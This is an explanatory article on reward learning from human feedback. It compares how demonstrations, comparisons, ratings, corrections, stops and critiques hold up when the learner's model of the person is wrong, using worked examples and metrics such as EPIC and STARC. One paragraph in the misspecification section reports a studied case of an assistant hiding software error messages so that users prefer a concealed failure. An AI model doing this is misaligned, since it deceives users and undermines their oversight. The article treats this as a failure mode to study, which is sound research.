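# Which kinds of human feedback degrade most gracefully when the human model is wrong

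## What does a learner assume about the person giving feedback?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers what people want from their actions and reactions, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. To provide this evidence, people can show the system how to do a task, choose between two of its attempts, grade an attempt, push a robot arm onto a better path, press a stop button, or write a few lines about what went wrong. Developers of language models rely heavily on choices between two attempts. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that the name of the whole approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, often refers only to this kind.

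A learner is a system that infers what a person wants from feedback such as a click or a push. To do this, it needs a human model, which is an assumption about how the person's feedback depends on what they want. The assumption is always partly false, because people are hurried, forgetful and inconsistent in ways that no formula fully captures. A false assumption may do less harm with some kinds of feedback than with others, which matters to anyone who has to choose a kind before knowing where the assumption will fail.

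### Why learn a goal instead of writing it down

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, point out that subtle preferences and trade-offs are hard to encode by hand, and that small mistakes can lead to unsafe behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the example of a robot arm that should move efficiently while keeping its distance from a person and a table. A designer who raises the weight on efficiency to smooth the motion in one setting may find that the arm passes too close to the person in another. Household robots pose a further difficulty because every home is different. The manufacturer cannot know where the new owners keep their plates or what annoys them, but the owners can react to what the robot does.

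Such a robot might carry a cup from the kitchen to the dining table, with a pale rug on the direct route. At each moment the robot is in some situation and takes some action, such as a step forward. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. The owner's reward function might give 10 for reaching the table, −1 for each step on the rug and 0 for everything else. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. The direct route takes four steps, with the second and third on the rug, so its return is 8. The way round takes six steps and avoids the rug, so its return is 10.

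A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Once the robot has a reward function, it can search for the policy with the highest expected return. The result also depends on the discount factor, γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward, so the returns above are unchanged. At γ = 0.8, the way round is worth 3.28 and the direct route 3.68, so the robot now does better by crossing the rug, even though the rewards are the same.

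The robot has no access to the owner's −1, so it has to estimate it from feedback. The theory assumes that a true number exists, but Metz and colleagues caution that there may be no true reward function where people judge by subjective and inconsistent standards, as with matters of taste.

### Feedback as a choice

The most widely used human model comes from Jeon and colleagues, who treat every piece of feedback as a choice. A person had some options and picked one, and the pick was good, or nearly so, by the reward function the person had in mind. The options form the choice set, C. Many options have no return of their own: pressing a button is not a trajectory, and neither is a sentence. A grounding function, ψ, therefore translates each option into a trajectory, or into several trajectories with a probability for each. The probability that the person picks option c is then

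P(c) = exp(β · G(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · G(ψ(c′))),

where G is the return (the average return, if c stands for several trajectories) and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The substance is in the numerator: P(c) is proportional to exp(β × return), so better options are likelier but mistakes occur. Researchers call a person who chooses in this way Boltzmann-rational. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliable the person is. At 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity the best option becomes certain.

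With only two options, A and B, the formula turns into the Bradley–Terry model, the standard one for pairwise comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (G(A) − G(B)))).

The two returns affect the probability of a preference only through their difference. If the robot's owner sees both routes to the table and there is no penalty for delay, the difference is 2, and the owner prefers the way round with probability 55% at β = 0.1, 88% at β = 1 and 99.8% at β = 3.

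The learner runs this calculation backwards to infer the reward function. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies its prior belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that candidate. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that each step on the rug has a reward of −1, or a reward of +1 because the owner wants to spare the wooden floor. The owner chooses the path around the rug. The robot's belief that the reward is −1 then rises from 50% to 88% if it assumes β = 1, rises to 99.8% if it assumes β = 3, and stays at 50% if it assumes β = 0. If the learner assumes the person is perfectly reliable, each choice rules out every reward function that ranks another option above the chosen one. The learner can combine several pieces of feedback, even of different kinds, by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each piece depends on the reward function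 and not on the other pieces.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, trace the Boltzmann rule to economics and psychology, where it is called the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Jeon and colleagues derive it from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a learner knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available return by some amount ε on average. Of all the probability rules that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no information beyond the shortfall. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This makes the rule a sensible default for a learner that knows little, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) build on the rule in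 *When Your AIs Deceive You* but say that it is false in practice.

There is also a limit to what feedback can reveal about the person. In the formula, β and the rewards appear only as a product, so the probabilities stay the same if every reward is doubled and β is halved, or if the signs of both are reversed. An owner who reliably picks the worst route under one reward function therefore looks exactly like an owner who reliably picks the best route under the opposite one. Lang and colleagues conclude more generally that a learner cannot work out both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) had already reported this negative result. Designers therefore have to supply some human model from outside the data, and Milli and Dragan (2019) warn in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this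 may replace the problem of specifying the goal with the equally hard problem of specifying the human.

### Six kinds of feedback in one scheme

The table shows how the six kinds of feedback fit. The entry for ratings follows *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). The others follow Jeon and colleagues, with the entry for critiques based on their treatment of spoken or written instructions. The last column gives the meaning of each kind of feedback when the person is perfectly reliable. At a finite β, these meanings hold only probabilistically.

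| Kind of feedback | Choice set | Stated or guessed | What the learner takes the choice to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have carried out | Guessed | No other trajectory in the set has a higher return |
| Pairwise comparison | The two trajectories on show | Stated | The chosen trajectory has the higher return |
| Rating | The points of the scale, applied to one trajectory | Stated | The return of the trajectory equals the score |
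| Correction | Every change the person could have made to the robot's run at that moment | Guessed | No other change would have given a higher return |
| Stop | Switching the robot off, or letting it carry on | Guessed | Standing still from that moment on beats the run as planned |
| Written critique | Everything the person might have written | Guessed | Trajectories that fit the words are better, on average, than trajectories that fit other words |

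The third column matters because a guess can be wrong. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off in guessing the choice set. Nobody could show a demonstrator every possible route, so a guessed choice set lets the learner benefit from a search that the person does in their head, but the learner never observes that search.

Even where the table has a single entry, researchers disagree on the details, and each variant assumes something slightly different about people. With demonstrations, for example, nobody can pick a whole trajectory in advance when outcomes depend partly on chance, so Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, break a demonstration into a series of smaller choices. The probability of action a in situation s is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q is the value of taking that action and then carrying on.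 They calculate Q as if the demonstrator's later choices will be just as noisy, while Baur and colleagues calculate it as if every later action will be perfect.

A learner can assume that a person's correction is the best one available, or only that it improves on what the robot was doing. Jeon and colleagues make the stronger assumption when a person pushes a robot arm. They translate the push into a smooth deformation of the planned path, with both ends fixed, and compare it with every other push the person could have given. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the weaker assumption and compare the corrected run only with the robot's original run. Jeon and colleagues also recognise this weaker version, as a separate kind of feedback that they call improvement.

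There are at least three models of how a person decides to stop a robot. Jeon and colleagues treat a stop as a choice between turning the robot off and leaving it on. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the robot's whole planned run and picks the best moment to end it, so the choice set contains every possible stopping time. Baur and colleagues assume that the supervisor may step in at any moment, rather than choosing among trajectories. The probability of stepping in rises as the robot's mistakes accumulate, with older mistakes counting for less, and a further parameter sets how unforgiving the supervisor is.

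### Why ratings and critiques fit less neatly

In a comparison, a person judges one trajectory better than another, whereas a rating concerns only one trajectory. In the scheme that Metz and colleagues set out, every score on the scale translates into the trajectory being rated. The unmodified Boltzmann formula would therefore make all scores equally likely under any reward function, and the learner would learn nothing from a rating. They use an equation instead, and train the learner so that its predicted return is as close as possible to the score.

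That repair takes the numbers on the scale at face value. Baur and colleagues assume only that the person has a noisy impression of how good the trajectory was and a set of cutpoints that divide good from fair and fair from poor. The score shows only which two cutpoints the impression fell between. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, since the step from 4 to 5 may mean more to someone than the step from 2 to 3. For the simplest scale, reward or punishment, Jeon and colleagues offer a third solution. They take reward to refer to the trajectory the robot carried out and punishment to refer to the trajectory the person had expected, because studies have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. Each of these models requires a common scale, a set of cutpoints or a guess at what the person expected, none of which a comparison needs.

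Written critiques are harder still. Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction such as "Avoid the rug" as standing for all trajectories consistent with it, each equally likely. Establishing which trajectories those are is itself a research problem. The learner also needs a list of other things the person might have said. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves, and the learner can infer that the person didn't want this only if "stay where you are" is on its list. Critiques also often do something other than instruct. "You were too slow near the sofa" judges a past run, describes a feature of it and suggests a remedy. Metz and colleagues model description separately, as a value that the person assigns to a whole class of situations and actions rather than a choice between trajectories.

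### Ways in which the human model can be wrong

Misspecification is any difference between the human model and how the person actually produces feedback. Any part of the formula can be misspecified, and several errors can affect the same piece of feedback.

A learner may assume the wrong noise level. Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work usually left out β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for all kinds of feedback, although giving a demonstration can be much harder than answering a comparison. A learner that mistakes a beginner at the joystick for an expert will treat every wobble of the arm as intended. This error can spoil the learned reward function even when the rest of the human model is right.

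Other errors are systematic and push in one direction, so more feedback does not average them out as it tends to do with random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from ideal behavior as noise may predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong.

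Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give such biases exact definitions. They begin with the Bellman equation, by which an ideal planner values a situation s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r + γ · V(s′)).

The value of a situation is the highest average, across the available actions, of the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation s′. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces separate biases.

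A short-sighted person plans with a γ that is too low, or plans only a few steps ahead. For example, if the owner of the cup-carrying robot minds the rug but plans with γ = 0.8, the owner will walk straight across it, and a learner that assumes γ = 1 will conclude that the rug does not matter. A related bias, hyperbolic discounting, makes people inconsistent over time. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

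Optimism changes the probabilities P in the equation. The person weights each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), so a positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are. An optimist who carries an overfull cup across the rug may hate spills but not expect one. Chan and colleagues model the illusion of control by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling, so that for large n the most likely outcome seems certain. They also model loss aversion, in which losses weigh more than gains, and the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment.

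People may also hold false beliefs about how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, argue that an action that looks poor can be close to ideal in the world as the person imagines it. A driver may brake too late on an icy road because they misjudge how quickly the car will stop, not because they want to skid. People can also be wrong about particular facts. In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone sets out for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed, and the walk looks pointless unless the learner accounts for that ignorance.

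A learner has the wrong choice set when it is mistaken about what the person could have done, or thought of doing. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, fuller bag next to it. A robot that believes the shopper considered both bags infers a preference for flashy packaging and high prices. These errors can do harm. The learner can detect one immediately if the person picks an option it thought impossible, but the choice itself doesn't reveal the error when the learner's set includes options the person never considered.

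The learner may also have the wrong idea of what the person is judging. When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual model has them add up the rewards inside each clip, a sum that Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They doubt that people do this. In their example one car is speeding towards a brick wall and has not yet hit it, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has collected no penalty so far, so its clip has the higher partial return, though few viewers would prefer it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Without chance events this is

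regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the value of a situation under the best policy. Regret and partial return also come apart over a lottery ticket that happens to win, which is a poor decision with a high return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) sets a third candidate beside these two, the change in expected return over the clip.

People can judge only what they see, and the learner may be wrong about how much they see. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages from the user. A user who assumes that no error message means success will prefer a run that concealed a failure over one that reported it. In their model, the person forms a belief about what happened from the visible part of each run and compares average returns under that belief, which serves as the grounding function.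 A standard learner assumes the person compared what actually happened, so it assigns the concealed failure the reward of a success.

Finally, the learner may be wrong about whether the person is teaching or merely acting. Milli and Dragan use a demonstration in which someone walks to a goal past a lawn, and the learner has to find out whether walking on grass is allowed. Someone who has no objection to grass and is just walking takes the lawn or the pavement with equal probability. Someone who wants to teach that grass is allowed always takes the lawn, because that sends the clearer signal. If the person takes the pavement, a learner that starts out undecided and assumes an ordinary walk should, ignoring noise, put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A learner that assumes a lesson will be certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was only out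 for a walk. Milli and Dragan point out that it may be difficult in practice to know whether a person is teaching, and that different people may do different things.

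## How can the fragility of different kinds of feedback be compared?

Every human model is partly false, so kinds of feedback can be compared by plotting the error in the learned reward function against the error in the human model. Feedback degrades gracefully when the curve slopes gently, so that a slightly wrong model produces a slightly wrong reward function. It is fragile when the curve rises so sharply that a tiny error in the model is enough to ruin the result. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) explain why the difference matters in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. When the curve is gentle, every improvement in the human model brings the learned reward function closer to the true one. If tiny errors can be catastrophic, reward learning looks ill-fated, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour.

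### A demonstrator who discounts the future

Suppose a person can take an item worth 1 now or wait two steps for an item worth 3. The learner is given the early item's value and must infer the late item's. It models the person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and no discounting. The person's β is 1, but they discount by a factor of 0.5 per step, so when they choose, the late item is worth 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to them. They therefore choose the late item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 0.75)), or about 44%.

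After many such demonstrations, the learner estimates the late item's value at 0.75, because a person who does not discount would take the late item 44% of the time if it had that value. This is less than the early item's value of 1, so the learner takes the early item and collects 1 instead of 3.

For any discount factor γ, the learner infers 3γ². This gives the whole curve:

| Person's discount factor | Late item taken | Value the learner infers | Error in the value | Performance loss |
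|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 2.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 1.47 | 1.53 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.92 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2 |

As the discount factor falls, the error in the inferred value grows smoothly, but the performance loss stays at zero until the discount factor drops below about 0.58, where the inferred value falls under 1, and then jumps to 2. The same misspecification therefore has a gradual effect on one measure and an abrupt effect on the other, so a claim that some kind of feedback is robust means little without a stated measure.

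### What a wrong model converges to

More demonstrations would not have helped this learner. Most learners fit their model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function under which the observed feedback would have been most probable. According to the history in *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017), Huber proved in 1967 that this procedure still settles on a definite answer when the model is wrong. Five years later Akaike identified the answer as the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's:

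D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)).

Here p(x) is the true probability of a piece of feedback x, and q(x) is its probability under the model. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows when the model assigns low probability to feedback that occurs often. With unlimited data, a learner converges to the reward function whose predicted feedback is closest in KL divergence to the feedback it observed. Statisticians call this limit the pseudo-true parameter. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the actual target of the fitting procedure.

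In the example, a learner using the true value of 3 would expect the late item 88% of the time. The divergence between that prediction and the observed 44% is 0.57. The learner reduces the divergence to zero by lowering the value to 0.75. The resulting reward function is wrong but fits perfectly, so no one could detect the mistake from these data.

A model can also learn nearly the right reward function while predicting feedback less accurately. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, constructed comparisons that no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce, but arranged them so that the best-fitting model still had the true scores. As they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the true ones about as closely as they did with data the model could fit. But with the most comparisons,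 the predicted preference probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, against 2.8 for data the model could fit. How well a model predicts feedback is therefore a poor guide to whether its reward function is right.

When no reward function fits all the data, what the learner infers also depends on the mix of feedback. Suppose a person takes the late item 44% of the time in demonstrations but prefers it 88% of the time in comparisons, and no single value explains both. With equal numbers of each, the best-fitting value is 1.66, and the learner rightly waits for the late item. If nine in ten observations are demonstrations, the best-fitting value is 0.93, and the learner takes the early item. With a correct human model, the proportions would have affected only how fast it learned.

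*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows a similar effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. When DPO cannot represent the true reward function, its result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. DPO can then reverse a preference, or leave the language model with a lower average reward than before training.

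### Separating misspecification from other troubles

A learned reward function can be wrong simply because the learner had too little data. Someone who takes the late item 88% of the time might still take the early one in three of the first five trials, and the learner would then infer a value of 0.59. More observations correct this error. The choice of observations also matters. Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy suffers when the compared pairs are poorly connected to the pairs used to evaluate the learner.

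Feedback can also be ambiguous, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind will never distinguish them. Suppose the cup-carrying robot gains 5 for entering the hallway and loses 5 for leaving it. Without discounting, the two rewards cancel on every run that passes through, so the choice of route can't reveal whether they exist. This is an example of potential shaping, which gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to the next situation s′. Such ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour in the world where the robot will act.

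Misspecification differs from ambiguity because plentiful data may single out a reward function that is wrong. Hong and colleagues separate the two problems by assuming that the data identify the reward function uniquely. Skalse and Abate (2024) do not assume this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and they find that ambiguity that is harmless under a correct model becomes dangerous under a wrong one.

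### Yardsticks for the result

Performance loss is the most direct measure. Researchers train a policy on the learned reward function and check how much true return it loses. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad score may only mean that the policy was trained badly. A good score can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks C above B. The error has no effect while A is available, because the robot goes to A. If A becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the worst of the three.

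The alternative is to compare the reward functions themselves. Hong and colleagues measure the squared distance between the functions' parameters, the numbers that define them. They argue that no guarantee about performance is possible when the future environment is unknown, since some environment will magnify any small difference between the functions. But *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a flaw in parameter distance. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the distance large but doesn't change which policies are better. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same step are only 0.02 apart, yet they lead to opposite behaviour.

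Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to be unaffected by differences between reward functions that don't change the best policy. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential shaping. Then it calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a broad sample of steps, which removes differences of scale and any constant shift. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it runs from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones. A small EPIC distance guarantees a small performance loss, even in untested environments, provided that the sample covers the steps that occur there.

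Because of this generality, the sample may include steps that are impossible in the training environment, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards are unreliable on such steps. EPIC also counts a kind of difference that it arguably should ignore. Suppose that a wet patch of floor makes the robot slip half the time. A reward of 2 for slipping and 0 for staying upright averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 in both cases. Switching between these rewards doesn't change any policy's expected return, but Skalse and Abate show that changes of this type can push the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

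STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances are unaffected by these changes, as well as by scale and shaping. Unlike EPIC, they can be computed only if we know, or can sample, how the environment responds to actions, but a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In the version that Skalse and Abate use, 1 means the opposite order and 0.5 means roughly unrelated, as nearly all pairs of reward functions are. The example with the two items has only two possible rankings, so the STARC distance jumps from 0 to 1 at the same point as the performance loss.

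Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case performance loss from above and below, with loss measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with performance loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and they got 0.9 instead of 0 for two equivalent reward functions, on a scale that ends at 2. The estimates still ranked the candidates correctly, but a single estimate from a continuous environment may be far off.

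Kinds of feedback can be compared by a retention ratio, which is performance under misspecification divided by performance with a correct human model. The experiments of Baur and colleagues allow this comparison. In the example, the ratio is 1/3. The ratio removes differences in how informative each kind is to begin with, which helps if fragility is the only concern. But a kind whose performance falls from 90 to 72 retains 80%, while one that falls from 50 to 45 retains 90% and is still the worse choice. The ratio also depends on where the performance scale has its zero. A robot that crosses the rug for a return of 8 instead of 10 retains 80%. If reaching the table earned a reward of 20 instead of 10, the same behaviour would return 18 out of 20 and retain 90%.

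### Why two theorems disagree about the same error

The choice of measure helps to explain an apparent conflict in the theory. Hong and colleagues proved that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the human model. They also showed that a wrong discount factor adds to this divergence at most in proportion to the size of the mistake, which is a limit on the slope. The first result assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere with curvature of at least c.

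Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no learner in a very wide class can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The guarantee therefore worsens abruptly rather than gradually as the error grows. This happens because potential shaping adds rewards that cancel out at one discount factor but leave a remainder at another. The learner cannot detect these added rewards in the data, so it may settle on a reward function where they are enormous, and the remainder then outweighs everything else.

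Both results are correct. Degradation is gradual for well-behaved models in which the data support only one answer. Abrupt failure is the worst case over all reward functions, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling some of them out in advance might avoid it. A designer who knows that only one or two numbers are uncertain, as in the example with two items, is closer to the first case. A large neural network that can represent almost any reward function is closer to the second, unless its training steers it away from extreme solutions.

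### Why equal errors are hard to define

The curve's horizontal axis, the amount of error, is as hard to make comparable as its vertical axis. Corrupting one item in ten does not introduce the same amount of error into every kind of feedback. For comparisons, it means reversing one answer in ten. In a demonstration, one wrong action in ten can send the robot off course for the rest of the run. Moving a rating by one point is a large change on a three-point scale and a small one on a hundred-point scale. Metz and colleagues added noise at what they call "comparable perturbation scales", but deciding which scales are comparable is a matter of judgement.

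KL divergence offers a common unit for model error, but it is not enough to compare the fragility of different kinds of feedback. A demonstration of a hundred steps contains a hundred choices and a comparison contains one, so matching divergence per choice gives very different amounts of model error from matching it per item. Equal divergences can also cause unequal harm. If the learner expects a person to take the late item 88% of the time, someone who takes it 70% of the time and someone who takes it 99.9% of the time both diverge from the model by about 0.12, but the learner infers a value of 1.8 from the first and 7.9 from the second.

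A cleaner comparison keeps the error in the person's head fixed and follows it into each kind of feedback.

### The same person gives other kinds of feedback

Suppose the person who discounts by 0.5 a step now compares two finished runs, one ending with each item. If they judge only the outcomes, the delay doesn't affect their choice. The late item is better by 2, so they choose it 88% of the time, and the learner correctly infers that its value is 3. If they imagine living through each run from the start, they discount the late item for the delay. They then choose it 44% of the time, and the learner infers a value of 0.75, the same as it did from demonstrations.

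Letting the person switch the robot off gives no protection either. Suppose the robot plans to lose 1 now and collect the late item two steps later. The plan is worth 2, but this person values it at −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, compared with 0 for switching the robot off. They let the robot continue 44% of the time, and the learner again infers that the late item is worth 0.75.

Fragility also depends on the options offered. If the person chooses between two late items worth 3 and 2, both two steps away, the difference feels like 0.25 instead of 1, so they pick the better item 56% of the time instead of 73%. The learner underestimates the gap but ranks the items correctly and loses nothing. Whoever writes the comparisons can pair options with equal delays, whereas a demonstrator has to choose from whatever the situation presents.

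A kind of feedback has no fixed fragility, but it determines which of the person's errors can enter the feedback and which options those errors affect. The formulas that Baur and colleagues use show part of this. Their models of comparisons and ratings need only the return of each run shown to the person, while their models of demonstrations and stops need the value of each action, which depends on a possibly mistaken forecast of everything that follows. The table extends this reasoning to the other kinds of feedback and to other errors.

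| Error | Demonstration | Comparison of finished runs | Rating of a finished run | Correction | Stop | Written critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Yes | Only if the person discounts what comes late in a run | Same as for comparisons | Yes | Yes | In advice on what to do |
| False beliefs about how the world works | Yes | No | Only if the person judges against what was achievable | Yes | Yes, unless the person can see where the plan leads | In advice and in explanations |
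| Options the person overlooks | Yes | No, both are on show | Only if the person judges against what was achievable | Yes | Rarely, as there are only two | Yes, in what they leave out |
| Clumsy hands or awkward controls | Yes | No | No | Yes | In the timing | No |
| Events the person cannot see | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A private standard for "good" or "bad enough" | No | No | Yes | In whether they step in | Yes | Yes |

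The entries for ratings are based on the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people judge a run by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Someone with false beliefs about what was possible will therefore give the wrong score. When someone compares two finished runs that began at the same point and involved no chance events, the false belief affects both judgements equally and cancels out.

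This protection disappears if the runs are cut into short clips. A viewer who sees a car speeding towards a wall has to predict what happens next, so false beliefs and short-sightedness can affect the comparison. In the stop model of Ghosal and colleagues, the person sees the whole planned run, which would rule out false beliefs about where the plan leads, but a supervisor standing next to a moving robot rarely sees the whole plan.

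## What happens when only the assumed noise level is wrong?

A learner's human model may be right about which options a person has, how far ahead they plan and what they can see, but wrong about β, which sets how often they make mistakes. This is probably the mildest misspecification, because a wrong β doesn't favour any particular option. But in simulations of demonstrations, comparisons and stops, Ghosal and colleagues found that a learner can do badly if it assumes too high a β, while too low a β does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a wrong β does not affect the learned ranking of policies. The two results are compatible because they assume different amounts of data and different knowledge about the size of the rewards.

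### Why overestimating β is worse

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions. In these, β̂ is the β that the learner assumes, c is the option the person picks, and G(c) is the return of c under whichever reward function the learner is considering.

They argue that any β̂ is safe if the person never makes a mistake, because the true reward function is always among those that make the observed choices most probable. This proposition is not strictly true, although the intuition behind it holds. Their proof is that a perfect person's choice, c, has the highest return under the true reward function, and multiplying all returns by β̂ doesn't change which one is highest. This shows that c is the best option under the true reward function, but not that the true reward function is the best explanation of c. Suppose a late item is worth either 3 or 5, and an early item is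 worth 1. A perfect person takes the late item in both cases. A learner with β̂ = 1 gives that choice a probability of 88% if the value is 3 and 98% if it is 5, so it favours 5 even when the truth is 3. The error is harmless here because the learner still ranks the late item above the early one.

A higher β̂ also makes the learner more confident. After one choice, its belief in a reward function is proportional to

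prior / (1 + Σ exp(β̂ · (G(c′) − G(c)))),

where the sum runs over the options c′ that the person passed up. At β̂ = 0 every term in the sum equals 1, so the belief stays where it was. As β̂ grows, the terms vanish for options worse than c and explode for options better than c. The belief therefore collapses onto the reward functions under which c was the best choice.

That is dangerous when the person makes a mistake. If their choice falls short of the best option by an amount d under the true reward function, that function gives the choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂ · d), which shrinks exponentially as β̂ rises. If the owner of the cup-carrying robot minds the rug but once picks the direct route by mistake, d is 2. Under the true reward function, the learner gives this mistake a probability of 12% at β̂ = 1 but only 0.2% at β̂ = 3. At β̂ = 3, almost any reward function that favours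 the direct route explains the mistake better than the true one does.

### Five pieces of feedback in a coloured grid

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, each in one of four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. A reward function gives each colour a number, and the four numbers form a vector of length 1. The learner considers 1,000 such vectors. A simulated person gives it five pieces of feedback of one kind, about randomly chosen starting points or runs. The learner then averages the reward functions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and plans using the average. The performance loss is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one.

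They compared three learners. The default learner assumes β = 1, the second is given the true β, and the third fits β in a calibration phase, in which the experimenters tell the person which reward function to pursue. The third learner is also given this reward function, so only β is unknown, and the learner picks the β that makes the person's choices most probable. For instance, someone who is told that the late item is worth 3 and the early one 1, and takes the late item 73% of the time, has a β of 0.5. In the grid, four known reward functions with five pieces of feedback each were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05 for each kind of feedback.

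With all three kinds of feedback, the default learner did clearly worse than the others when the person was much noisier than it assumed. The fitted learner did about as well as the one that knew the true β. The default learner's performance hardly suffered when the person was more reliable than it assumed, but the squared error in its reward vector grew. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constant shifts in the rewards, which can leave behaviour unchanged. Another likely reason is that an uncertain learner averages over vectors pointing in many directions, and the average is shorter than any of them.

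*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how the best assumed β changes with the amount of data. Its experiments covered every pairing of true and assumed β across four levels, from random to nearly perfect. With a single demonstration, the learner did best when its assumed β was set below the person's true β. With 7 or 15 demonstrations, the true β mattered more, but a slight underestimate still worked better than an overestimate. The experiments measured the probability that the learner assigned to the best action, so the results do not translate directly into performance loss.

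### Why a wrong β can be harmless

Skalse and Abate's theorem covers learning from demonstrations with unlimited data. Halving β changes behaviour in the same way as halving every reward, so a learner that assumes β is 1 when it is actually 0.5 infers half of each reward, apart from differences that never affect the ranking of policies. This also halves every policy's expected return, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In later work, they restate the result as a STARC distance of zero for any wrong β. The guarantee no longer holds if the learner makes even the slightest error about discounting or about how the world responds to actions.

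β may even depend on the reward function, as it would if people took more care when more was at stake. The theorem does not cover a β that varies between situations, such as that of an owner who is careful in the kitchen and careless in the hallway. In that case the learned ranking of policies may be wrong. But Skalse and Abate also proved that the learner still finds the best policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any worse one and never rules out any action completely.

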